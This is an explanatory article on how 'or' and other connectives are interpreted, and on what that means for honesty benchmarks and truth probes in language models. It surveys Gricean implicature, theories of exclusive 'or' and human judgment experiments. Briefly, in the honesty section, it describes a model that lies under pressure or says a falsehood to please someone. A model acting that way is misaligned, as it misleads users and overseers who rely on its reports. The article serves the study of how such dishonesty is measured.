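# Pragmatic Readings of "Or" and Other Logical Connectives in Evaluations of Language Model Honesty

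## What is being tested when a model judges "A or B"?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict and produce more text. To test whether a model knows facts and reports them truthfully, researchers often show it statements and compare its answers with an answer key. Most of the statements are simple, like "The city of Paris is in France." Others are compounds, which researchers build from simpler statements using connectives, words such as "or", "and", "if" or "not". The key for the compounds usually follows classical logic. Ordinary speakers don't always seem to, and "or" is the best-known example.

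The sentence "It is the case either that Paris is in France or that Tokyo is in Japan" is true in classical logic, which requires only one part to be true. Here both are. A reader who takes "or" to mean "one but not both" will therefore call the sentence false, even though they know where both cities are.

The sentence follows a template from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studied how models represent true and false statements internally. Marks and Tegmark drew the two statements about cities independently, so some of their "or" items have two true parts. Other "or" items can't, such as the sentence in *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) that places the city of Malacca either in Malaysia or in Vietnam. One city can't be in two countries, so it makes no difference here whether the reader takes "or" to exclude both.

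### Three readings of one sentence

There are four possible combinations of truth and falsity for two statements A and B. Three readings of "A or B" matter for what follows:

| A | B | Inclusive: at least one | Exclusive: exactly one | Conjunctive: same as "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | **true** | **false** | true |
| true | false | true | true | false |
| false | true | true | true | false |
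| false | false | false | false | false |

The inclusive reading, which is the one used in classical logic, differs from the exclusive reading only in the top row. So only a both-true item (an "or" statement whose two parts are both true) can show which reading a person or model is using. Items like the Malacca one can't distinguish the two readings, no matter how many are tested.

The conjunctive reading seems unnatural for an English "or", but the table includes it because an item with two true parts can't rule it out. A model that treats "or" as "and" would still answer "true" to the Paris–Tokyo sentence and be marked correct. Testers need items with exactly one true part to detect this.

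The word "either" in the template doesn't settle whether "A or B" rules out both, because English "either … or" is not always exclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunction* (2016) illustrates this with "Nobody ate either rice or beans", which means that nobody ate rice and nobody ate beans. French *soit … soit*, by contrast, does seem to force "not both" in plain statements.

### What a sentence says and what a speaker suggests

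The standard account of the gap between logic and ordinary talk comes from the philosopher Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In one example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker says only that the friend hasn't been to prison, but suggests something more, perhaps that he is the sort of person who might steal the money. Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature. He thought that the supposed differences between logical symbols and words like "or" came largely from mistaking implicatures for meanings.

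A listener who hears "Mary is patriotic or quixotic" (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) normally concludes that she is at least one of the two, that she isn't both, and that the speaker doesn't know which. On Grice's view, the sentence literally means only that at least one part is true. "Not both" is a scalar implicature, an inference that a stronger statement the speaker could have made (here, the one with "and") is false. "The speaker doesn't know which" is an ignorance inference. One reason to keep both inferences out of the literal meaning is that a speaker can cancel them. It isn't contradictory to say "Mary invited John or Bill or both", or to tell someone that the prize is in the attic or the garden while admitting to knowing which.

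If Grice is right, the Paris–Tokyo sentence is literally true and only the suggestion of "not both" is false. A sensible person could still answer either "true" or "false", because they may judge the literal content alone or everything the sentence conveys, and they have only one word to answer with. A linking hypothesis is an assumption about how people or models get from an interpretation to an answer. Without one, an experimenter can't infer a reading from an answer.

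### Accuracy, honesty and the answer key

A model's statement is accurate if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the model believes. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. A model that knows the capital is Canberra but says "Sydney" to please somebody is both inaccurate and dishonest.

Researchers dispute whether models have beliefs in the human sense, so they need a working substitute. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether models lie under pressure, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. A model lies when it makes a statement that differs from this belief, intending the receiver to accept it. They score accuracy on the belief itself. They argue that many earlier tests presented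 as measures of honesty only measure accuracy, which makes models that know more look more honest.

The difference between saying and suggesting also matters for human honesty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she replies "I have to work." If she does have to work but is going to the party anyway, she may have misled Alan, but she hasn't lied. By the same standard, someone who asserts "A or B" while knowing that both parts are true may be misleading without lying.

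A truth label, also called the ground truth, is the answer that a benchmark counts as correct for an item. Bürger and colleagues write it as +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, with no value for "true on one reading". "Paris is in France" doesn't need such a value, but for a both-true item, somebody has to choose a reading of "or" before assigning the label, knowingly or not. Marks and Tegmark restricted "truth" to the factuality of statements and wanted the statements in their main datasets to be simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous. Their facts about cities meet that standard, but the "or" in a statement joining two of them arguably doesn't.

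Labels also feed into a second kind of test, which doesn't rely on the model's answers. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, its activations. A truth probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to tell true statements from false ones. The recipe in Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, is typical:

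- Feed the model a labelled statement and record the activations of one layer at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence.
- Subtract the average over all the training statements, which leaves a vector $\tilde{h}$.
- Find the weights $w$ for which $p = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde{h})$ best predicts the labels, where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

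For a new statement, a $p$ near 1 means that the activations resemble those of the statements labelled true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expresses the hope that an ideal probe would reveal whether the model believes the text. That would be very useful for catching lies, because researchers could compare what the model believes with what it says.

Actual probes fall short of the ideal. Poulis and colleagues trained one on plain statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small Meta model. From layer 4 onwards it was nearly perfect on such statements, but between layers 4 and 10 it got them almost exactly backwards when they contained "not". In those layers the probe had mostly picked up something tied to whether a sentence was affirmative or negative. They also found that the direction $w$ changes when the prompt instructs the model to assess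 correctness. A probe's output is therefore evidence about what the model believes, not a direct record of it, and the quality of that evidence depends on the layer, the task and the prompt.

### Why a model might answer "false"

Suppose a model accepts "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" but rejects "Paris is in France or Tokyo is in Japan". The model may have failed to combine the two facts, or it may have combined them correctly but read "or" as exclusive, which is also a legitimate reading. Both explanations produce the same score. However, a reasoning failure would be a reason to distrust the model's logic elsewhere, whereas the exclusive reading is one it shares with many of the people who wrote its training text.

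A model can do badly on "or" for reasons other than pragmatics. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on compound ones. The probes did better than chance on both "and" and "or", but noticeably worse on "or" for three topics (classes of animals, symbols of chemical elements, and Spanish translations). Bao and colleagues tentatively suggest that "or" may be harder for the model to interpret. An exclusive reading of "or" could explain the result only if the test included items in which both parts are true. The statements came from the collection of Bürger and colleagues, and if the "or" items for those topics are built like the Malacca sentence, the exclusive and inclusive readings give the same labels, so the exclusive reading can't explain the weaker performance.

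The pattern of errors helps to tell the explanations apart. A model that consistently reads "or" as exclusive gets only the both-true items wrong. A model that consistently reads it as "and" gets those items right but misjudges the ones with exactly one true part. A reasoning deficit could produce errors on any items, including only the both-true ones, in which case it would look the same as an exclusive reading.

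A model that answers "false" may also be reacting to the oddness of the Paris–Tokyo sentence rather than judging it untrue. Nobody who knew the facts would put them that way, and it's hard to think of a question that the sentence would helpfully answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similarly odd sentence, in which "or" joins Napoleon's birth in Corsica to a claim about the number of the beast. It also reports the linguist Mandy Simons's proposal that people expect the parts of an "or" statement to be relevant alternatives to each other. The parts of the Malacca sentence meet this expectation because they are rival answers to the question of where Malacca is, but the parts of the Paris–Tokyo sentence aren't obviously relevant alternatives.

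People do reject "or" sentences for reasons other than falsity. In *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines*, Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues (2024) converted several experiments with human participants into text for models. In the set-up, a character sees three open boxes and a closed "mystery box", and knows that the mystery box has the same contents as one of the open ones. In the critical case, every open box holds a yellow ball and none holds a blue one. The character says that the mystery box contains a yellow ball or a blue ball, and the participant judges this "good" or "bad".

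Exactly one part of that sentence is true, so the sentence is true on both the inclusive and the exclusive reading. It is a bad description because "or" suggests that the speaker doesn't know which ball is in the box, when the speaker plainly does. In the original experiments, people drew this ignorance inference more readily than an ordinary scalar implicature, and the best of the models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested mostly followed the human pattern. "Good or bad" does invite complaints about the speaker more than "true or false" would, and a benchmark item has no speaker. Still, the experiment suggests a test. A model that rejects sentences because they are unhelpful should also reject "Paris is in France or Tokyo is in Brazil", while a model that reads "or" exclusively would have no reason to.

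An answer format with only "true" and "false" can hide differences between how models and adults judge a sentence. *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) looked at sentences with plural subjects, which raise the same problem as sentences with "or". If three of five patients improved, adults often judge both "The patients improved" and "The patients didn't improve" to be neither completely true nor completely false. A two-option task records such a judgment as "false". The study gave seven small open models a third option, "neither". The models avoided "true" for both sentences in 61 to 97 percent of scenarios, depending on the model, which would have looked much like adult behaviour in a two-option task. But they chose "neither" for both in only 5 percent of scenarios on average, and four of the seven most often answered "false" to both.

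That result cuts two ways. It confirms that a forced choice lumps "false" together with "not quite true", so a bare "false" on a both-true item is weak evidence of what the model made of the sentence. It also counts against assuming that a model which answers "false" is privately holding some subtler view, because these models had the chance to express one and mostly didn't. (They had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and the prompt told them to act as a "strict logician".)

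### What "corrupt" could mean

If models sometimes read "or" differently from the answer key, whether that corrupts an evaluation of honesty depends on the kind of damage meant.

Some labels in the answer key may be wrong, marking "true" where a competent speaker could reasonably answer "false". Such a label is wrong only relative to a reading of "or", so the key is fine if the benchmark's instructions state that "or" includes "both". It is a problem when the instructions leave the reading open but the scoring accepts only one.

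Bad labels could lead to wrong rankings of models, but they don't always. If every model reads "or" in the same way, they all lose the same marks and their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when one model reads "or" inclusively and another exclusively. Part of the gap between their scores then comes from how they interpret the word, even though it appears in the table as a difference in knowledge or truthfulness.

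The most serious error would be to conclude wrongly that a model lied. A lie detector might take the model's acceptance of "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan", infer by classical logic that the model believes "Paris is in France or Tokyo is in Japan", and report a lie when the model calls that sentence false. But if the model understood the sentence as "exactly one of these is true", it believed the sentence was false and said so. That answer is honest under the definition that Ren and colleagues use, and the mismatch arose because the detector inferred the wrong belief.

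## Why does "or" often suggest "but not both"?

Someone says "Kai had peas or broccoli last night", and the listener concludes that Kai didn't have both. If Grice was right that "or" doesn't mean this, the listener must have worked it out from the speaker's choice of words. Sauerland (2004), in *Scalar Implicatures in Complex Sentences*, starts from this example. The usual reconstruction of the reasoning goes like this:

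1. The speaker said "peas or broccoli".
2. "Peas and broccoli" was available, just as easy to say, and stronger. Whenever the "and" sentence is true, so is the "or" sentence, but not the other way round.
3. A cooperative speaker makes the strongest relevant statement that they have grounds for.
4. So the speaker didn't have grounds for "peas and broccoli".
5. The speaker knows whether Kai had both.
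6. So Kai didn't have both.

The first four steps assume only ordinary cooperation. Step 5 adds an assumption about what the speaker knows, and a lot depends on it.

### From "not sure of both" to "sure that not both"

Let $K\varphi$ mean "the speaker is certain that $\varphi$", with $\neg$ for "not", $\wedge$ for "and" and $\vee$ for the inclusive "or". Step 4 gives the weak conclusion that the speaker isn't certain that both hold, $\neg K(A \wedge B)$. To reach step 6, the listener needs the strong conclusion that the speaker is certain that they don't both hold, $K\neg(A \wedge B)$. The weak conclusion is true of a speaker who only glimpsed something green on Kai's plate, but the strong one isn't.

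The linguist Gerald Gazdar, whose 1979 rules for computing such inferences became standard, derived the strong conclusion directly. Scott Soames and Laurence Horn objected that Grice's principles support only the weak one. Sauerland keeps both, calling the weak conclusion the "primary" implicature and the strong one the "secondary" implicature. To get from the first to the second, Sauerland assumes that the speaker has a settled view on whether both parts hold, written $K(A \wedge B) \vee K\neg(A \wedge B)$.

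Besides the sentence with "and", the speaker could have said "Kai had peas" or could have said "Kai had broccoli", and each of these is stronger than "Kai had peas or broccoli". The same reasoning therefore gives $\neg K A$ and $\neg K B$, which together are the ignorance inference. But if the listener strengthened these two in the same way, they would conclude that Kai had neither peas nor broccoli, which contradicts what the speaker said.

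Sauerland's solution is to draw all the weak conclusions first and then strengthen only those that stay consistent with them and with the sentence. Suppose the speaker were certain that Kai had no peas. Since they are also certain of "peas or broccoli", they would be certain of broccoli, which contradicts $\neg K B$, so that strengthening is blocked. Nothing blocks $K\neg(A \wedge B)$, so the listener concludes, as people usually do from such a sentence, that Kai had at least one of the vegetables but not both, and that the speaker doesn't know which.

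If any sentence A could compete with "A and B", then "It's raining" would compete with "It's raining and John sneezed", and so would suggest that John didn't sneeze. To prevent this, Sauerland lets "or" compete with two unpronounceable connectives, one that makes the whole sentence equivalent to its first part and one that makes it equivalent to its second. He admits that this is "more of a technical trick, than a real solution".

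The linking assumption is a bigger problem. A speaker who isn't certain of A can't be certain of "A and B". So once the listener has drawn the ignorance inference, the only settled view the speaker could have about whether both are true is that they aren't, and assuming a settled view amounts to assuming the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone would expect a speaker who doesn't know which part is true to know whether both are. The speaker might know, for example, that Kai's canteen allows one vegetable per person. But a listener who also knows that rule can infer "not both" from it without considering the word "and".

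The linguist Bart Geurts accepts this consequence. According to Bade, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into pragmatic strengthening from a new training paradigm*, he holds that listeners simply judge how likely it is, in the circumstances, that both parts are true, and that "not both" isn't an implicature.

### When the facts do the excluding

Many of the sentences offered as proof of an exclusive "or" are not evidence about the word's meaning. In *Or* (1977), the philosopher Pelletier examined examples from a number of logic textbooks. One was "Today is either Monday or Tuesday". Listeners rule out both because no day can be both, and they would do the same if "or" were inclusive. The sentence about Malacca being in Malaysia or Vietnam works the same way. Another textbook offered a rule that taxpayers must file "exactly one return", which may be single or joint, but there the words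 "exactly one" rule out filing both. Simons (1998), in a dissertation also titled *Or*, credits Barrett and Stenner with a similar complaint in 1971.

Pelletier proposes a stricter test, under which an "or" is exclusive only if the sentence is false in every situation, however far-fetched, where both parts are true. In his example, someone says "I'll either be with Arlene or with Suzi tonight" and goes to a bar with Arlene, where they happen to meet Suzi, and the three spend the evening together. Pelletier thinks the speaker clearly said nothing false and didn't lie.

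Simons gives a contrasting example, "Either I will eat dinner at home or I'll eat out with Cleo." If the speaker planned all along to do both, listeners will probably feel that she misled them. The sentence has the same form as Pelletier's, and both parts turn out true in both stories, but the stories differ in what the speaker knew when speaking. An implicature should be sensitive to this difference because it depends on the speaker's knowledge, whereas the truth of a sentence about the evening's events should depend only on the events.

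### Is "or" ambiguous?

An alternative explanation is that English has two words "or", one inclusive and one exclusive. Tarski and many textbook authors held some version of this view, although they disagreed about how often the exclusive "or" occurs. *The British Idealists on Disjunction* quotes Quine, who thought that "indisputable instances of the exclusive use" were rare.

The classic objection to treating "or" as ambiguous comes from negation. Pelletier points out that the negation of the menu sentence "Coffee or tea comes with the meal" is "Neither coffee nor tea comes with the meal". If the "or" were exclusive, the menu sentence would be false in a restaurant that serves both, so its negation would be true there, which is absurd. Simons concludes that a defender of ambiguity has to explain why the exclusive sense disappears after "not". Ordinary ambiguous words keep both senses after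 "not", so "He didn't go to the bank" can still be about money or about a river.

But the negation argument seems weaker than its reputation. Nicolae and Sauerland, in *A contest of strength*, appeal to the principle that people prefer the stronger of two possible readings unless it conflicts with the context. They use it for a different theory, but it would also help the view that "or" is ambiguous. In a plain sentence, the exclusive reading is stronger because it also rules out the case where both options are true. After "not", the inclusive reading is stronger, because "not (at least one)" rules out more than "not (exactly one)". So even if "or" is ambiguous, a listener who follows the principle will hear it as exclusive in plain sentences and inclusive after "not".

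How people read "or" also depends partly on the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, as Anna Szabolcsi observed, the counterparts of "We didn't close the door or the window" in Hungarian, Russian, Italian and French mean only that at least one of them stayed open.

The sentence "She didn't invite John OR Bill, she invited both," said with heavy stress on "or," doesn't show that "or" has an exclusive sense. Simons describes Horn's account of similar denials, such as "It isn't warm in here. It's stiflingly hot!" The speaker is objecting that "warm" is too weak a word and doesn't think the room is cold.

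The argument from longer lists is harder to answer. Suppose someone says that she will have dinner with you, go out with Cleo, or stay at home. She suggests that exactly one of the three will happen. Applying the logician's exclusive "or" twice can't explain this reading, because, as Simons shows with a truth table, the sentence would be true when exactly one part is true or when all three are. If all three are true, the first two combine to "false", and "false" combined with the true third part gives "true".

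The simple Gricean argument fails on the same sentence, as Simons also points out. A speaker who avoids "A and B and C" suggests only that not all three hold, so two of them still could. Sauerland's richer set of alternatives fixes this, because it lets the listener exclude "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C" separately. Simons prefers the explanation that people hear each part as a complete answer to some question, such as what the speaker will do for dinner, and so assume that only one part is true.

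People can add "or both" to an "or" sentence without contradicting themselves, which is the standard sign that "not both" is an implicature. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who believes "or" has two senses can say that "or both" shows which one the speaker had in mind. The linguist James Hurford even used the phrase to argue for an exclusive sense. He noticed that "John is an American or a Californian" sounds wrong, and proposed that "or" can't join two parts if one entails the other. "You may have salami or pastrami, or both" sounds fine, but if its first "or" were inclusive, "both" would entail "salami or pastrami" and break the rule. Hurford concluded that the first "or" must be exclusive.

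Pelletier answers that the rule is wrong because it would also forbid "A, B, C, D or all of the above", which nobody objects to. He considers the Californian sentence merely redundant and "or both" an emphatic afterthought.

The choice between an inclusive and an exclusive "or" seems too narrow. Ariel and a co-author examined all 1,053 uses of "or" in a collection of recorded American conversation and found a far wider variety of readings. In the most frequent one, the parts serve only as examples of a broader category. In two of the readings, the speaker isn't necessarily committed to either part being true, which fits neither the inclusive nor the exclusive "or".

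### A silent "only"

A newer theory, which Gennaro Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector set out in 2012, puts the exclusion into the grammar of the sentence. On this view, speakers can attach an unpronounced operator that works much like "only". Nicolae and Sauerland define it like this: the operator, $Exh$, applied to a sentence $p$, asserts $p$ and denies every alternative to $p$ that $p$ doesn't entail. If "A and B" is the relevant alternative to "A or B", then

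$$Exh(A \vee B) = (A \vee B) \wedge \neg(A \wedge B).$$

"John talked to Mary or Bill" therefore has two parses that sound identical, an inclusive one without the operator and an exclusive one with it. On the exclusive parse, "not both" is part of the sentence's literal meaning, so the listener needn't assume anything about how much the speaker knows. This is a kind of ambiguity theory, but the ambiguity is in the structure of the sentence. The theory also avoids the problem with three-part lists, because the operator can rule out the pairs if they count as alternatives.

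Because the operator can attach to part of a sentence, it also offers a solution to Hurford's puzzle. "Only salami or only pastrami, or both" doesn't break his rule, and the same analysis can apply to Pelletier's "all of the above."

"Kai had the broccoli or some of the peas" suggests that he didn't have all of the peas, although "some" appears inside one half of the "or". Inferences like this one don't settle the matter in favour of the grammatical view, because a Gricean account can also derive them. Supporters of the grammatical view once thought it couldn't, and Chierchia took such inferences as a reason to abandon Grice's approach. Sauerland's article, largely a reply, uses a two-step procedure to derive the inference from the speaker's choice not to use the alternative "Kai had all of the peas".

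Bade and colleagues tested a sentence whose meaning depends on whether "or" is exclusive or each half contains a silent "only". Yolanda had spinach, eggs and potatoes for lunch, and "she liked the spinach and the eggs, or she liked the potatoes". With an exclusive "or", she could still have liked the potatoes and the eggs, but not the spinach. With a silent "only" on each half, if she liked the potatoes, she liked nothing else.

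The experimenters first trained people on simple "or" sentences, with feedback that pushed them towards either the literal or the strengthened interpretation. The training carried over to the complex sentences, which were new to them. If participants had learned to give "or" its exclusive sense, they shouldn't have reached the stronger reading. This is good evidence against the view that "or" has two senses. It doesn't favour the grammatical account over Grice's, because a single operation on the whole sentence can produce the same reading.

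Nicolae and Sauerland find "Mary will visit John or Bill, and possibly both" acceptable but "Mary will visit either John or Bill, and possibly both" odd. Following Spector, they conclude that the theory's silent "only" is optional with a bare "or" but compulsory with "either … or". This conclusion is compatible with "Nobody ate either rice or beans", because an "only" attached outside "nobody" has nothing left to exclude. It is harder to reconcile with Pelletier's example of his evening with Arlene and Suzi, because his sentence contained "either" and he was sure that it wasn't false.

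### Why "or" sounds odd when everybody knows the facts

The ignorance inference requires fewer assumptions than the "not both" inference. If the speaker had known that Kai had peas, they should have said so, and the listener can conclude from this alone that they didn't know. The ignorance inference also doesn't depend on whether both parts are true, so it causes problems in a much wider range of sentences.

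Simons points out that it is very odd to say "Either she owns a truck or she owns a station wagon" after "Jane owns a truck", and just as odd after "Jane doesn't own a truck". She explains such cases using Robert Stalnaker's model of conversation, in which the participants share a stock of assumptions and assertions are meant to add to it. If the participants already accept A, "A or B" adds nothing, and if they already reject A, it adds exactly what the shorter "B" would. If they already know whether each part is true, no "or" sentence made from the two can add anything.

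"Paris is in France or in Spain" is therefore strange to say to an adult, although exactly one part is true. The Malacca sentence sounds fine to someone who doesn't know where Malacca is and silly to someone who lives there. Simons allows that the usual conditions don't apply when the normal rules of conversation are suspended. A true-or-false quiz may be an exception of this kind, but the person or model answering has to recognise that it is.

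On Grice's view, this oddness never makes a sentence false. In *Ignorance and Grammar*, Meyer disagrees about at least some sentences. She argues that the suggestion of ignorance in "Al drank some or all of the beers" comes from the grammar, and that neither Grice's successors nor earlier grammatical theories can explain it. If the same were true of a plain "A or B", the sentence could be false simply because the speaker knew which of the two was true.

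### "Or" as a set of possibilities

All of these theories start with the inclusive "or" and add something to it. A psychological approach starts instead with what people imagine when they hear the word. Johnson-Laird, Quelhas and Rasga (2021) argue in *The mental model theory of free choice permissions and paradoxical disjunctive inferences* that people reason by building mental models of possibilities. On their account, "A or B" presents several possibilities together, each of which holds by default until the listener learns otherwise.

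Their evidence comes mainly from inferences on which people's judgments differ from standard logic. When a waiter says "You can have sole or lobster", people infer that they can have sole. This inference is invalid in standard logics of permission, because the sentence could be true if only lobster were allowed. The inference from "It may snow" to "It may snow or it may rain, or both" is valid, but people tend to resist it.

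Followers of Grice have proposed ways to derive the waiter's offer as an implicature. Johnson-Laird and colleagues reply that people draw the same kind of inference when they are told that one of the assertions "It may snow" and "It may rain" is true and the other is false. That wording contains no "or" for a listener to compare with "and".

If the possibilities in "A or B" hold only by default, a listener who learns that one is false can drop it and keep the rest. In 2000 the linguist Thomas Ede Zimmermann proposed that "A or B" means roughly "possibly A, and possibly B". Johnson-Laird and colleagues object that, on this reading, finding out that A is false would refute the whole sentence, when it ought to tell the listener that B is true. The reading also gets negation wrong, because "You can't have sole or lobster" rules out both dishes, whereas denying a list of two possibilities should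 rule out only one or the other.

### True, false or ambiguous?

On Grice's account, "It is the case either that Paris is in France or that Tokyo is in Japan" is true, and it isn't clear that it misleads. A reader who knows where both cities are won't conclude "not both", because they know that both parts are true. They could reject the sentence only because "or" would normally suggest "not both".

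If exclusion comes from the facts, or from Geurts's judgment of what is likely, there is even less reason to answer "false", because the location of Paris does not affect the location of Tokyo.

On the ambiguity theory, the sentence is true in one sense of "or" and false in the other, so a truth label is correct only once somebody has chosen the sense. If a bare "or" can carry a silent "only", the sentence is likewise true on one parse and false on the other. The preference for stronger readings favours "false", but it does not apply when the stronger reading conflicts with the context. When the task is to check the sentence against known facts, it is unclear whether those facts should count as context.

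On the grammatical theory, "either" may make the silent "only" compulsory. If so, the Paris–Tokyo sentence has just the exclusive parse, and the label "true" is a mistake.

Zimmermann's proposal has the strangest consequence, which is that "or" gets the conjunctive reading for anyone who knows all the facts. The only possibilities left for that person are the actual ones, so "possibly A, and possibly B" holds only if A and B are both true. This makes the Paris–Tokyo sentence true and "Paris is in France or in Spain" false. The default version avoids this because a listener can rule out Spain without making the sentence false. Under that version, whether an item with two true parts counts as true would depend on whether the listener's set of possibilities included "both" to begin with.

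## How do people judge "A or B" when both parts are true?

The theories of "or" disagree about whether the Paris–Tokyo sentence is true, so it makes sense to ask people. Experimenters usually do this with a truth-value judgment task, in which they describe or show a situation and ask participants whether a sentence about it is true or false. Psychologists have run such tests on "or" sentences with two true parts since the 1970s, and participants have disagreed every time.

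*Linguistic-pragmatic factors in interpreting disjunctions* (Noveck, Chierchia and colleagues, 2002) reviews three early studies of adults. Scott Paris (1973) showed people slides, including one of a boy riding a bicycle and a dog lying down. About 75 percent called "The boy is riding a bicycle or the dog is lying down" true, and 67.5 percent did so when the sentence used "either … or". Evans and Newstead (1980) briefly flashed letters and numbers with rules such as "Either there is a P or a 4", and 57 percent answered "true" when both were present. Braine and Rumain (1981) had a character say "Either there's a cat or there's a frog in the box" about a box that held both, and 50 percent of the adults said the character was right.

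Most people in these studies answered consistently rather than guessing. When Evans and Newstead repeated their test in three blocks, 57 percent of participants consistently answered "true", 23 percent consistently answered "false", and about a fifth changed their answers.

Noveck and colleagues think Scott Paris got so many "true" answers because inferring "not both" takes effort, and people had less to spare when they had to combine two unrelated pictures. Chevallier and colleagues later found support for this idea in *Making Disjunctions Exclusive* (2008). They got more exclusive answers when they made people wait three seconds before responding, and when they emphasised the "or" in print or speech. Another possible explanation is that a boy's bicycle and a dog's posture aren't rival answers to any question, so people have no reason to expect only one to be true. This would apply to the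 Paris–Tokyo sentence too.

### Statements and questions

Noveck and colleagues also ran their own experiments, with French students who had never studied logic. The students read premises about letters on a hidden blackboard and judged whether a conclusion was correct. The most important problem had the premises "If there is a P then there is a Q and an R" and "There is a P", and the conclusion "There is a Q or an R".

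The conclusion follows in classical logic, but 15 of 20 students rejected it. This is a much higher rate of exclusive answers than in the earlier studies. Noveck and colleagues attribute this to their simpler materials. The word "and" in the premise may also have contributed by prompting readers to compare it with "or".

Johnson-Laird objected that the students might have read "or" inclusively and rejected the conclusion only because it is weaker than the premises support. To check, Noveck and colleagues kept the premises and offered the conclusion "There is a Q", which is also weaker than it could be. In two further experiments, 92 percent of 25 students and 75 percent of 20 students accepted it. They took this as evidence that people don't reject a conclusion just because it is weaker than it could be.

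The check isn't decisive, because "There is a Q or an R" is even less informative than "There is a Q", so people might accept the second and still reject the first. A different problem provides better evidence. Given the premises "If there is a P then there is a Q or an R" and "There is a P", 80 percent of the 25 students accepted the conclusion "There is not both a Q and an R". That conclusion doesn't follow on the inclusive reading, and Johnson-Laird's objection can't explain why people would accept it, because the objection only explains why they might reject a weak conclusion.

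The result reversed when Noveck and colleagues kept the original premises but turned the conclusion into a question, "Is there a Q or an R?" Of 20 students, 16 said yes. The researchers had predicted this from a pattern in English grammar. "Or" tends to be inclusive where a speaker can use "any", such as in questions ("Are there any cookies left?") and the "if" part of a conditional. Their results for "if" sentences mostly agree. When the premises listed a P and a Q separately, along with "If there is a P or a Q then there is an R", 85 percent of the first group concluded that there was an R.

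In the last experiment, 32 students saw both the statement and the question, in one of two orders. Of those who saw the question first, 69 percent said yes to it, while only 13 percent of those who saw the statement first accepted it. But 27 of the 32 gave the same answer both times, so only 19 percent of those who had already judged the statement said yes to the question. The five who switched all said yes to the question and no to the statement.

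Whether the experimenter uses a statement or a question, and what people see beforehand, can therefore change the result a lot, even though both choices seem trivial. Anyone who compares a model with these students would have to match both.

### Does "either" make "or" more exclusive?

Logic textbooks tend to use "either … or" to illustrate the exclusive connective, and Nicolae and Sauerland tested whether ordinary speakers hear it as more exclusive than plain "or". Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely it was that a sentence like "Sandy bought a dress or a shirt" suggests that Sandy didn't buy both. In the first experiment, 80 people each saw only one of the two forms. The average ratings, 5.67 for "or" and 5.77 for "either … or", did not differ significantly.

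When 30 new participants saw both forms, the averages were 5.66 and 5.95, and this time the difference was significant. It stayed significant in two more experiments, one with extra filler sentences to disguise the purpose and one that asked whether Sandy-type sentences imply that the person bought "only one of these things". So the two forms seemed to differ only when people could contrast them, and even then by only about 0.3 points.

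These ratings measure what a sentence suggests to someone who doesn't know the facts. Asking people to accept or reject the sentence when both parts are true is a different task, and it gave a different result. Nicolae, Petrenco and colleagues tested 564 people in English, French, Romanian, Russian and Greek (*Exclusivity and exhaustivity of disjunction(s)*, 2024). Participants watched a game in which a character called Henry guesses how a story will continue, for example "She will bring a bouquet or balloons". The next picture shows her with both, and the participant says whether Henry's guess was right. Henry guesses before seeing that picture, so his uncertainty is natural and "or" doesn't sound odd.

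Each person saw only one form of "or", so no one could compare forms. The simple forms had rejection rates from 20 percent (Romanian *sau*) to 54 percent (Greek *i*). Of the nine longer forms, such as "either … or" and French *soit … soit*, eight had rates between 60 and 75 percent. English speakers rejected significantly more guesses with "either … or" than with plain "or". No form in any language was exclusive for everyone, which counts against the theory that some forms must always exclude "both".

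The two sets of results could both be right if plain "or" and "either … or" suggest "not both" about equally strongly, but people are less forgiving of "either … or" when the suggestion is false. However, Marty and Nicolae's *Conjunctive Disjunctions* used almost the same guessing game with about 90 English speakers and found little or no difference between the forms. "Either" probably increases the share of exclusive answers, but no particular figure is reliable. This matters for the Paris–Tokyo sentence because Marks and Tegmark's template contains "either", so data on plain "or" may make the sentence's label look safer than it is.

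### More options than "right" and "wrong"

People can notice that a sentence says too little without thinking it bad enough to call false. Katsos and Bishop (2011), who call this pragmatic tolerance, showed it in children, who had often seemed not to notice such sentences. They asked children to reward a puppet with a small, big or huge strawberry, depending on how well it had described something. On average, the children gave smaller strawberries for true descriptions that said too little than for true descriptions that were suitably informative. A task with only "right" and "wrong" as answers can't detect this tolerance, because a tolerant child and a child who noticed nothing both answer "right".

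Adults show the same tolerance with "or". Jasbi, Waldon and Degen (2019), in *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate*, recruited 200 people online for a card game. Each card showed one or two animals, and participants judged a blindfolded character's guesses about what was on it. Different groups had two, three, four or five possible answers to choose from. The table gives their judgments of guesses such as "There is a cat or a dog on the card" when the card showed both animals.

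| Answers offered | "Wrong" | In between | "Right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, right | 38% | – | 62% |
| wrong, neither, right | 23% | 11% | 66% |
| wrong, kinda wrong, kinda right, right | 6% | 55% | 39% |
| wrong, kinda wrong, neither, kinda right, right | 6% | 57% | 37% |

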